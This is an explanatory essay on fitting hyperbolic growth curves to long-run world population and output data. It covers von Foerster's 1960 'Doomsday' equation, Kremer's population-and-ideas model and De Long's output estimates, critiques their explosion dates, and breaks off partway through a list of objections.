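# Using long-run output growth fits to date technological acceleration

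## World output and the curves fitted to it

World economic growth has accelerated at least twice in the past 10,000 years, with the agricultural revolution and again with the industrial one. A few researchers have asked whether past output can show when growth will next accelerate. They take estimates of world output over centuries or millennia, find a simple equation whose curve fits them closely, and extend the curve into the future. Some of these curves reach infinity on a particular date. A population equation from 1960 gave Friday 13 November 2026, and the model fitted to world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) has a median date of 2047. Roodman writes that infinite output "seems crazy", but he thinks a curve that fits the past so well may still carry some information about the future. Whether it does depends a good deal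 on how the fitting works.

### What the output figures measure

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. For modern years, it is the sum of countries' gross domestic products (GDPs). The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a draft introduction to the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts, gives GDP as the value of output minus intermediate consumption (the materials and services that producers use up), adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. To compare countries, statisticians convert currencies at purchasing power parities, which reflect what money buys in each place, because market exchange rates would exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries.

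The real growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, after adjusting for price changes. If output rises 5% in money terms while prices rise 2%, real growth is about 3%. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world real growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

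Economists use the word "gross" in two senses. In GWP and GDP it means before subtracting depreciation, the wear on machines and buildings during the year. Subtracting that wear and the depletion of natural resources gives net domestic product. The working group of international agencies that maintains the national accounting rules, ISWGNA (2024), planned to name growth in net domestic product as the conceptually preferred measure, for use alongside GDP growth.

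Fits to world output use "output" in the GDP sense, which differs from "gross output" in the accounts for single industries. Gross output is roughly total sales, with intermediate inputs included. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of a kayak maker, whose gross output is its revenue from kayaks and whose value added is what remains after subtracting the cost of fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. GDP includes only value added. Gross output counts some things twice. For example, BEA notes elsewhere that a baker's eggs appear in the farmer's sales and again in the price of the cake. For the United States as a whole, Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) put gross output at nearly double GDP.

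For most of the record, gross world product (GWP) is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per head. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people at $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, with both figures in 1990 dollars. Before 1500, Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's few benchmark years by assuming that income per head moved with population, so the early part of the output series mostly reflects the population estimates. He also borrows rough margins of error for the population figures, which widen from ±1% in 2000 to ±25% in 1700 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE.

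Explanations of growth usually also use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the usual measure of technology. If an economy doubles its workers, their skills and its factories, one would expect output to double and TFP to stay the same. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example in which technology doubles in the same generation as these inputs, so output quadruples, and the extra factor of two is the rise in TFP.

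### The growth equation

Write y for output, t for time in years, and dy/dt for the speed at which output is rising. The equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s and B are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. Dividing both sides by y turns the left-hand side into the proportional growth rate, g:

g = s·y^B

B, the scale exponent, is the power of output to which the growth rate is proportional, and it largely determines the shape of the growth curve. If B is 0, y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, so output grows exponentially at the constant rate s, like compound interest. At 3% a year, for example, output doubles about every 23 years. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and growth is hyperbolic.

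The solution, with y0 for output today, is

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the bracket shrinks steadily as the years pass. Output is that bracket raised to a negative power, so when the bracket reaches zero, output is infinite. This happens at t = y0^(−B)/(s·B). Today's growth rate is g = s·y0^B, so the same expression simplifies to

years to infinity = 1/(B·g)

with g as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03. The calendar year this leads to is the explosion date. It marks where the model breaks down and is not a literal forecast.

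The case B = 1 shows how output can reach infinity in a finite time. If growth today is 0.05% a year, the formula gives 1/(1 × 0.0005), or 2,000 years. With B = 1 the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 1,000 years, the next 500, then 250, 125 and so on, and the sum approaches 2,000 years without exceeding it. After ten doublings output is 1,024 times its starting level, and the infinitely many doublings that remain all fit into about two years. With a smaller positive B the total time is longer but still finite. At B = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

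*Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, analyzes Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output. Each time the world economy doubled in size, the absolute amount it added per year rose by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or roughly 2.8 to 3.4, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Exponential growth would give a factor of exactly 2. AI Impacts estimates that, starting from 1% growth, output would become infinite in about 200 years, which matches 1/(0.5 × 0.01). With a B of 0.75, it would take about 133 years.

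The g in the formula is the fitted curve's growth rate at today's level of output, which may differ from the measured rate. Putting in the IMF's measured 3.1% gives about 65 years until the explosion if B = 0.5 and 32 if B = 1. AI Impacts finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged well behind the long-run trend. A curve fitted to the whole record will therefore be growing faster at today's output than the world is, and its explosion date will be earlier than the measured rate would suggest.

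A few more years of data wouldn't settle much either. With B = 0.5 and growth at 3.1%, the equation implies that the growth rate rises by about 0.05 percentage points a year. The IMF's growth figure falls by 0.4 points from 2025 to 2026, a change about eight times as large.

### Checking the shape by eye

Before estimating anything, a researcher can plot the data on axes that turn the candidate curve into a straight line, and look.

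Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of output is plotted against time, because equal steps up the vertical axis are equal multiples ($1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion). World output since 10,000 BCE is far from a straight line on this plot. A constant growth rate joining Roodman's first and last figures would be about 0.09% a year, doubling output roughly every 775 years, but output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019. This rules out a single growth rate for the whole of history. Over a few decades, the plot is much less useful for telling exponential from hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbola still far from its explosion date also looks nearly straight.

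For hyperbolic growth the horizontal axis has to change as well, to the logarithm of the years remaining until some chosen end date. Call that date T. The solution above can take the form

y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

and so log y equals a constant minus 1/B times log(T − t), which is a straight line whose slope gives B. At B = 1, output rises tenfold every time the remaining years shrink by a factor of ten; at B = 0.5 it rises a hundredfold. Roodman draws this plot with 2047 as the end date, and the line runs so close to the points that the agricultural and industrial revolutions become what he calls "gentle ripples".

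The fit is less impressive than it looks, because somebody had to choose the end date first. Roodman acknowledges that he took 2047 from his own model, which he had fitted to the same data. Choosing the date this way helps the points line up, and a line drawn afterwards doesn't show how uncertain the date is. The graph also can't be used to estimate the date, because its axis ends at the chosen year, so any rising straight line on it reaches infinity in that year, whether it is 2047 or 2100.

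The ancient data don't help in choosing between 2047 and 2100 as the end date. From 10,000 BCE, the two dates are 12,046 and 12,099 years away, which is nearly the same point on a logarithmic scale, but from 2019 they are 28 and 81 years away. Changing the end date therefore leaves thousands of years of points almost where they were and moves the last few sideways. This gives whoever picks the date a fair amount of freedom to straighten the recent end of the line. The logarithmic vertical scale also makes errors look small. Roodman's series spans a factor of 46,000, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two sits off the line by only about 6% of the graph's height.

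Plotting the reciprocal of output, 1/y, against ordinary time doesn't require choosing an explosion date in advance. If B = 1, then 1/y = s·(T − t), a straight line that slopes downwards and reaches zero at the explosion date. An upward bend away from the line means that growth has slowed relative to that path, and a downward bend means that it has sped up. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, applies this check to population. He finds straight stretches from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950, then a brief boost around 1950 followed by slower growth. He sees no downward bend at the industrial revolution and concludes that it did not boost population growth.

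Nielsen's fitted coefficients give a reason to doubt dates obtained this way. His three lines reach zero, where population becomes infinite, in about 100 BC, AD 2013 and AD 2037. An analyst in 500 BC using his method and data would have expected an infinite population within about four centuries, but growth instead went through a long transition to a slower hyperbola. AI Impacts reports a similar scatter for output. Growth from 0 to 500 implies a divergence between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the later twentieth century.

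The reciprocal plot has its own weaknesses. It is straight only if B is exactly 1. If B is 0.5, one over the square root of output falls in a straight line, while 1/y curves and flattens as it nears zero. Under Nielsen's rule for reading bends, that flattening would count as a slowdown, even though growth would be accelerating throughout. Reciprocals also magnify small values. With population in billions, Nielsen's fitted reciprocals fall from about 220 in 10,000 BC to 0.4 in 1950, so the oldest and least reliable estimates take up most of the graph, and he needs a separate panel to show the last 2,000 years.

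### How readily one input replaces another

The growth equation contains only output. It does not distinguish workers from machines, so nobody can work out from it alone how growth changes when machines take over more of the work. That depends on how readily one input replaces another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

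Suppose a café can wash its dishes by hand or by machine, and wages rise 10% relative to the cost of running the machine. If the café raises its ratio of machine hours to staff hours by 20%, σ is about 2, and the two inputs are substitutes because σ is above 1. If it raises the ratio by only 2%, because somebody still has to scrape, load and stack, σ is about 0.2, and they are complements because σ is below 1.

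In principle σ could be different for every mix of inputs. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is a production formula that keeps it the same throughout. For capital K and labour L it reads

Y = A·[a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, A is TFP, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on capital. At σ = 1 exactly, the outer exponent would require division by zero. As σ approaches 1, though, the formula approaches a simpler one, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Roodman builds his theoretical model of growth on the Cobb-Douglas form, with more inputs than these two, and so fixes σ at 1 from the start.

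## 1960 to 1993: population equations and a theory of acceleration

Researchers fitted the growth equation to population before anyone fitted it to output. Because income per head was near subsistence for most of history, a curve that fitted one would roughly fit the other. The most famous population curve, which reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short article in *Science* by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois.

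### The equation of 1960

The article starts from ordinary exponential growth. Let N be the number of people and a the birth rate minus the death rate, so that

dN/dt = a·N

Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Population then follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

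Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be an exception, because they can communicate and cooperate. They borrowed the language of game theory: a population that communicates well enough stops being a crowd of rivals and becomes a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so extra people could make the environment less dangerous and improve living conditions. To express this, they let a rise with N:

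a = a0·N^(1/k)

where a0 and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a0·N^(1+1/k), which is the growth equation of the previous section with people in place of dollars and a scale exponent B of 1/k.

They described the dependence of a on N as "weak", which it would be if k were large. With k = 10, doubling the population would raise its growth rate by only 7%. But the fit gave a k of almost exactly 1, at which doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The argument about coalitions gives a reason why growth might rise with population, but it doesn't imply a particular value of k, which had to be estimated from the data.

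The data were 24 estimates of world population from almanacs, encyclopedias, yearbooks and the demographic literature, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The authors threw out figures that looked like copies of one another, and they left 1958 out of the calculation. Least squares, the standard method of minimising the squared gaps between a curve and the data, then gave

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

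where t is the calendar year. The typical gap between curve and data is about 7%, which is small for estimates as rough as these. On this curve the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, so it is about 0.1% a year with 1,000 years to go and 1% with 99 years to go.

The authors also ran the curve backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the beginning of the universe. They treated this lightly, remarking that the assumption of communication loses some of its meaning that far back.

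### How precise the date was

The 0.87 in the equation falls in mid-November, but two decimal places of a year are too coarse to identify a single day. The exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) notes that von Foerster was born on 13 November, so the curve reaches infinity on what would have been his 115th birthday. The stated error was ±5.5 years, or roughly mid-2021 to mid-2032.

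It isn't clear how they got either figure. They wrote that they estimated the date, the constant and the exponent together by least squares. Roodman finds this hard to imagine when people calculated with slide rules. He thinks they most likely chose the date somewhat informally, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms with the date held fixed. If he is right, that fit cannot have produced the ±5.5 years.

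Even a correctly calculated error would measure only how precisely 24 points determine the date if the equation is true and stays true. To go further, the authors argued from history that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they themselves could predict it to within about 10. But the time remaining was shrinking too, and the errors are about a quarter of the time left for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the authors. All four forecasts also predict where the curve goes, which is little evidence that the population will follow it.

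They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, since 69 years is a small addition to two thousand. But the extrapolation was huge in terms of population, because the curve has population growing almost tenfold between 1960 and 2020, with infinitely many doublings still to come.

Changing the data and fitting method moves the date a long way. In *The World Population Singularity*, Downey fitted the same kind of hyperbola by trial and error to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1950, and his curve reaches infinity in 2100. He notes that the most recent points lie above the curve and rise more steeply. Giving those points more weight would have produced an earlier date, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

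### Where population left the curve

The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when about 3.0 billion were alive, and about 27 billion for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion. To show when the equation began to fail, the table below compares it with the estimates that *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists for the decades up to 1990. The growth columns show average annual growth over the ten years after each date.

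| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | – |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | – | – |

In the 1950s and 1960s population grew faster than the curve, and by 1970 it was about 13% above it. The growth rate then stopped rising, although the equation predicted that it would keep climbing, and by the 1980s it was below the predicted rate. The lead took years to disappear, so population totals stayed fairly close to the curve well after the equation had stopped predicting growth correctly.

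This explains why the usual date for the divergence, 1993, is so late. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of the equation in 1994. Actual and predicted population were so close by then that a slightly different estimate would move the crossing by a year or two. Anyone testing the equation could have seen signs of the divergence in the growth rate about two decades earlier.

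The predicted date also depended heavily on which growth figures were used. In the 1960s measured growth was 2.0% a year, faster than on the fitted curve. Putting that figure into the formula 1/(B·g) gives about 49 years until the explosion, which places it around 2014. An analyst who relied on the latest growth figures would have moved the date more than a decade earlier, just as the acceleration was ending.

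The growth rate fell so far that population did not keep up even with exponential growth. If population had kept growing at the 1960s rate, it would have reached nearly 12 billion by 13 November 2026, but it was a little over 8 billion on that date.

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition. In a poor society with high mortality, parents have many children, and many of the children die. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies reduce deaths first, while births stay high, so the population grows quickly. Later, births fall too. According to the UN figures that Roodman cites, women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children each in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

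Researchers explain the second step in several ways. Downey stresses that parents who expect their children to live choose to have fewer. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) adds contraception and the move to cities. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor, who argues that advancing technology raised the demand for education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. It hardly matters for the 1960 equation which of these causes was most important. Better living conditions raise population growth in the equation, and no choice of a0 and k can make them eventually lower it, as they do in the transition.

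The authors thought the explosion could be avoided. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and listed other people's suggestions, including heavy taxes on larger families. IBTimes UK notes that the world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing because death rates have also fallen.

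It is unclear how seriously they meant the date. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work ridiculous and plainly absurd, and the authors defended their calculations, according to Ámbito's *Una ecuación matemática anticipó el fin del mundo para noviembre de 2026* (2026). Soon after publication, *Time* magazine reported that von Foerster did not expect people to fill the universe and was illustrating what uncontrolled growth leads to, according to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026). Kremer presumes the date was a joke. Ecology and demography textbooks still cited the curve, as did a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

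When the predicted date came in 2026, most of the coverage treated it as a curiosity. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* relayed an account in which the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dated the peak in population growth to the early 1960s. It also described the 1960 model as exponential, as Origo had. This mistake hides the interesting part of the model, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity and so would not have given a date.

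Two specialists gave the more useful comments in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, said the model agreed extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall accepted the mathematics but objected to treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. His objection seems reasonable, because the pattern in the table above breaks within about a decade of publication. But it doesn't explain how anyone in 1960 could have known that the pattern was temporary.

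### A refit with a peak in place of infinity

Yakovenko, a physicist, returned to the equation in 2025 with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that a hyperbola still fits very well from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030, only a few years later than the original equation did. Before about 1700, he needs a different, much slower curve. This is a substantial correction to the 1960 paper, which used one equation for two thousand years.

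It also conflicts with Nielsen's reading of the same kind of plot. Yakovenko plots 1/population against time and sees the line become about four times steeper around 1693, which he attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Nielsen saw a straight line from 1400 to 1950. Data before 1800 are so sparse that careful researchers can disagree about whether the plot shows the industrial revolution.

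After 2000 the points rise above Yakovenko's line, which means that population is growing too slowly for the hyperbola. He therefore changes the formula. Close to the present, the new version is approximately

N = 2.63×10^11 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

When 2030 is far away, the 32² has little effect, so the curve is close to an ordinary hyperbola. The quantity under the root cannot fall below 32², so population peaks at about 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. Yakovenko took the idea from quantum physics, where researchers use the same technique to keep two curves from crossing.

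The formula fits past data well, but this supports the forecast much less than it seems to, because most of the forecast is built into the formula. The formula requires the peak to come in the year when the hyperbola would have reached infinity, and the decline to mirror the rise. Population in 2062 must therefore return to its 1998 level, which Yakovenko's fit puts at 5.82 billion. That is a 29% fall from the peak in 32 years, and the formula includes no information about births, deaths or ages to justify it.

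A peak of only 8.23 billion people in 2030 already looks doubtful. In the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses, world population was 8.062 billion in 2023, just 168 million below that peak. It grew by about 83 million a year between 1990 and 2023. At that pace it would pass 8.23 billion in 2025, and at half that pace in 2027.

The United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age, expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving its peak closer to the present and expects it to keep doing so. He also says that a delay of a decade or two beyond 2030 would be minuscule on the scale of human history. That is true, but an error of that size is large for someone trying to date the peak. His refit is better evidence that the hyperbola has ended than of what comes next.

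### Kremer's model: land, people and ideas

The 1960 paper presented a curve and loosely explained it by human cooperation. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same curve from standard economic assumptions, using a model that combined two old ideas.

Kremer's model combines two ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's idea that the available technology limits population. The second is Simon Kuznets's argument, made in 1960 and later repeated by Julian Simon, that a larger population contains more people capable of important discoveries, from which everyone can benefit. This argument rests on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. One farmer's use of an improved plough design does not stop another from using it, and inventing it costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Ronald Lee had already combined the two ideas in a 1988 model, and Kremer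 says that his own follows similar lines.

Begin with output. Land is fixed, and output Y depends on technology A and population N:

Y = A·N^α

with α between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of workers on the same land less than doubles the harvest, so for a given technology income per head falls as population rises:

Y/N = A / N^(1−α)

Next comes Malthus. There is some level of income, m, at which population neither grows nor shrinks. Above it more children survive, and below it population declines. Kremer first assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so income per head always equals m. Setting A/N^(1−α) equal to m and solving for N gives the number of people whom the land can support:

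N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore produces more people at the same standard of living. In growth rates,

growth of N = (growth of A) / (1−α)

Kremer suggests one-third as a generous figure for 1−α, land's share of output. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The last assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. If r is research productivity per person,

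growth of A = r·N

Combining the last two equations gives

growth of N = r·N / (1−α)

The population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the growth equation with B = 1 and almost exactly what von Foerster and his co-authors had found by fitting. Kremer notes in a footnote that this equation would give an infinite population in finite time without the demographic transition.

The relationship applies to the world as a whole, or to places with no contact with each other, so it gives no reason to expect more populous countries to grow faster. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but can use technology invented anywhere.

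The prediction that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, at least, depends on the particular formulas. Roodman notes that Lee's version has the same feedback between people and technology, and its solutions can grow faster and faster, but they never reach infinity at a finite date. With Kremer's production function, they do. An economist can therefore accept that people produce ideas and ideas support people without accepting that growth becomes infinite at a particular date.

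The exponent is sturdier. In the basic model each discovery raises technology by a given percentage. Charles Jones had objected that discoveries may become harder to make as technology advances, and Kremer allows for this with

growth of A = r·N^ψ·A^(φ−1)

where ψ measures how strongly research output rises with population, and φ how strongly it rises with existing technology. Substituting as before makes population growth proportional to N raised to the power

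B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If ψ and φ both equal 1, B is 1. If φ is 0 instead, each discovery adds a fixed amount to technology, so the percentage gain from each one shrinks as technology advances. If 1−α is one-third, B is then 2/3. Growth still accelerates, because the rising number of inventors more than makes up for the shrinking percentage gain from each discovery.

### What the population figures can test

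Kremer's population estimates run from 125,000 in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. The estimates before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come mostly from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones mainly from the United Nations. For each of 37 intervals, Kremer compares the growth rate with the population at the start of the interval.

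In Kremer's simplest regression, each extra billion people goes with population growth that is 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept is close to zero, as the theory requires. The 1960 curve gives a growth rate of about 0.52% at a population of one billion. The two results are strikingly close, but they are not independent, since both draw on the same thin historical record. Kremer did not extrapolate his line. Extended from the 1990 population, it reaches infinity in about 36 years, in 2026, the same year as the 1960 curve.

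He then estimates the exponent, B, from the data. Using intervals up to the one that begins in 1960, and giving longer intervals more weight, he gets 1.22, the figure Roodman quotes, with a standard error of 0.112. The range within two standard errors is about 1.0 to 1.44, which barely includes the simple model's value of 1. Three other versions, which change the weighting or add the most recent decades, give 0.91, 1.03 and 1.43. Kremer advises taking these estimates "with a grain of salt". All four are far above zero, which indicates that growth accelerated, but they differ somewhat on how sharply.

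Random errors in the ancient figures should, if anything, have hidden the positive relationship between population and its growth rate. Underestimating the population in one year makes the growth that follows look too high, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Kremer also finds a positive relationship in three other sets of world estimates, and in separate figures for Europe, China and India. Later critics have doubted whether the ancient data can support such tests.

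The upward trend is clearest over very long periods. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The trend is much less regular over a few centuries. The Mongol conquests, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty interrupted it. World population was lower in 1400 than in 1200, and the same in 1650 as in 1600. If Kremer gives every interval equal weight and uses ordinary significance tests, the relationship disappears during several of these episodes.

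More accurate population figures would still not show whether population growth caused the acceleration, because technology alone could have caused it. Suppose that population has no effect on invention, so ψ is 0, but each invention makes further inventions so much easier that φ is 4. The formula for B again gives 1, so population would follow the same curve without contributing to the acceleration.

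Kremer rules this out with modern evidence. If φ were 4, the growth rate of technology would rise with the cube of its level, so the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made technological growth eight times as fast, which did not happen. This evidence leaves open the possibility that φ was high for thousands of years and then dropped, but Kremer finds that less plausible because modern science is more systematic, so one discovery should lead more easily to another. His other answer is to look for places that developed separately.

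### Lands that the sea cut off

When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges that had joined the continents. This nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats the flooding as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones began with more people. On his theory they should have invented more and, by 1500, been ahead in both technology and population density.

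| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

The order of technology matches the order of size. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with tools the Tasmanians lacked, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

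The test avoids a problem that affects every regression on world population, which is that any two rising series tend to move together. But it compares only five places. Large landmasses also differ from small ones in other ways that could help technology, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and a ranking by area cannot separate those advantages from the number of inventors. The pattern is also less clear for population density than for technology, because Tasmania's density range extends above mainland Australia's figure. Kremer attributes this to Australia's deserts.

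Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. To get the Old World from its starting density to 4.85 people per square kilometre by 1500, he needs population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each billion people, more than six times the figure in his simplest regression. Even with that higher figure, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate. He suggests several possible reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BC is too low and that technology spread slowly within regions. The regional comparison is good evidence that more people meant more invention, but weak evidence for the exact equation used to derive a date from that claim.

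### What falling fertility does to the mechanism

Explosive growth in Kremer's model depends on a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The demographic transition breaks the loop at the second step. Technology still improves, but families have fewer children and use the gains to live better, so the improvement no longer adds inventors at an increasing rate.

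His fuller model shows how this happens without any outside shock. Population cannot adjust immediately, because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. For thousands of years this hardly mattered, since technology improved slowly enough for births to keep up. But technology grew faster as population rose, until births could no longer keep up and income per head began to climb above subsistence.

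At first, higher income raised population growth because fewer people died. Kremer assumes that above a certain level, higher income lowers population growth instead, and he cites theories and studies of fertility in support. Once technology is improving faster than population can grow, income must eventually pass that level, and the resulting slowdown in population growth ends the acceleration. Kremer stresses that the cause is higher income and lower fertility, not overpopulation or environmental collapse.

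Kremer had the advantage of writing after the slowdown began. The two most recent growth rates in his data were already below the trend, and he built the full model partly to account for them. When he weighted longer intervals more heavily, he found little evidence of a break in 1970, although an unweighted test did find one. Some 30 years after population growth peaked, a regression on a million years of data still did not settle whether the trend had ended. Kremer thought this slowdown differed from earlier ones because no war, epidemic or tyranny was holding population down.

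What happens to economic growth afterwards depends on φ. If φ is 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. It goes on rising while population rises, and levels off if population does. If φ is below 1, technology may speed up for a while as a delayed effect of earlier population growth, but it then settles at a growth rate of

ψ·n / (1−φ)

where n is the growth rate of population. Kremer works through an example in which technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. Combining this with the historical pattern gives a ψ of 6/5 and a φ of 2/5, so technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run. With those values, halving population growth would eventually halve technological growth, and a constant population would bring it down towards zero.

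The same theory therefore explains thousands of years of acceleration and gives a reason to expect a slowdown afterward. Acceleration would resume only if output again increased the supply of whatever produces ideas. Later economists have asked whether machines could take the role population once played.

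## 1998 to 2001: a million years of world output and two ways to fit it

Kremer tested his theory on population because nobody had estimated world output for most of history. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, estimated it by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per head. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considered only two datasets for long-run world growth, De Long's and the Maddison Project's, so a few of De Long's choices in a short working paper have had a lot of influence. By 2001, researchers had fitted his series with both a chain of ordinary exponentials and a curve that reaches infinity.

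### How De Long estimated ancient incomes

Maddison had estimated world income per head for 1820 to 1992. De Long used a pattern in those figures to estimate income for earlier years. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 dollars. This relationship accounts for about 84% of the variation.

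De Long interpreted the link between population growth and income in Malthusian terms. If income above subsistence makes population grow, then population growth can be used to estimate how far above subsistence people were living. For the year 1, population growth was about 0.055% a year, after some smoothing. Multiplying 0.055 by $1,165 gives $64, and adding about $340, his figure for a population that is hardly growing, gives his income estimate of $404.

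De Long's last step was to adjust for new goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which ignores that nobody in 1800 could buy most of today's products at any price. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. De Long reckoned that three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. If the old kinds account for a quarter, the range of goods has quadrupled, so he multiplied the growth in income per head since 1800 by four. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without it.

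The adjustment raises growth in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold, or from 2.1% to 2.8% a year. De Long spreads the gain evenly over the two centuries and applies none of it earlier, so his preferred series contains an extra 0.7 percentage points of annual growth that begins in 1800 by assumption. This assumption accounts for part of any sudden acceleration found in the series around that date.

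When Roodman built his own series in 2020, he kept roughly the same population figures but rejected the other two steps. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate because, as Roodman points out, their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. De Long had already warned that the agreement "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

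On incomes, Roodman objects that the pattern comes from the period when the world was escaping the Malthusian trap, so it may say little about the millennia spent inside it. He also reconstructed the calculation and found some debatable choices:

- Some of the incomes in the regression, including those for 1850 and 1875, were themselves imputed.
- De Long matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next 50 years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five.
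- His smoothing averages three neighbouring intervals equally, whatever their length. For the year 1, the 13 years from AD 1 to 14 count as much as the two centuries before them.

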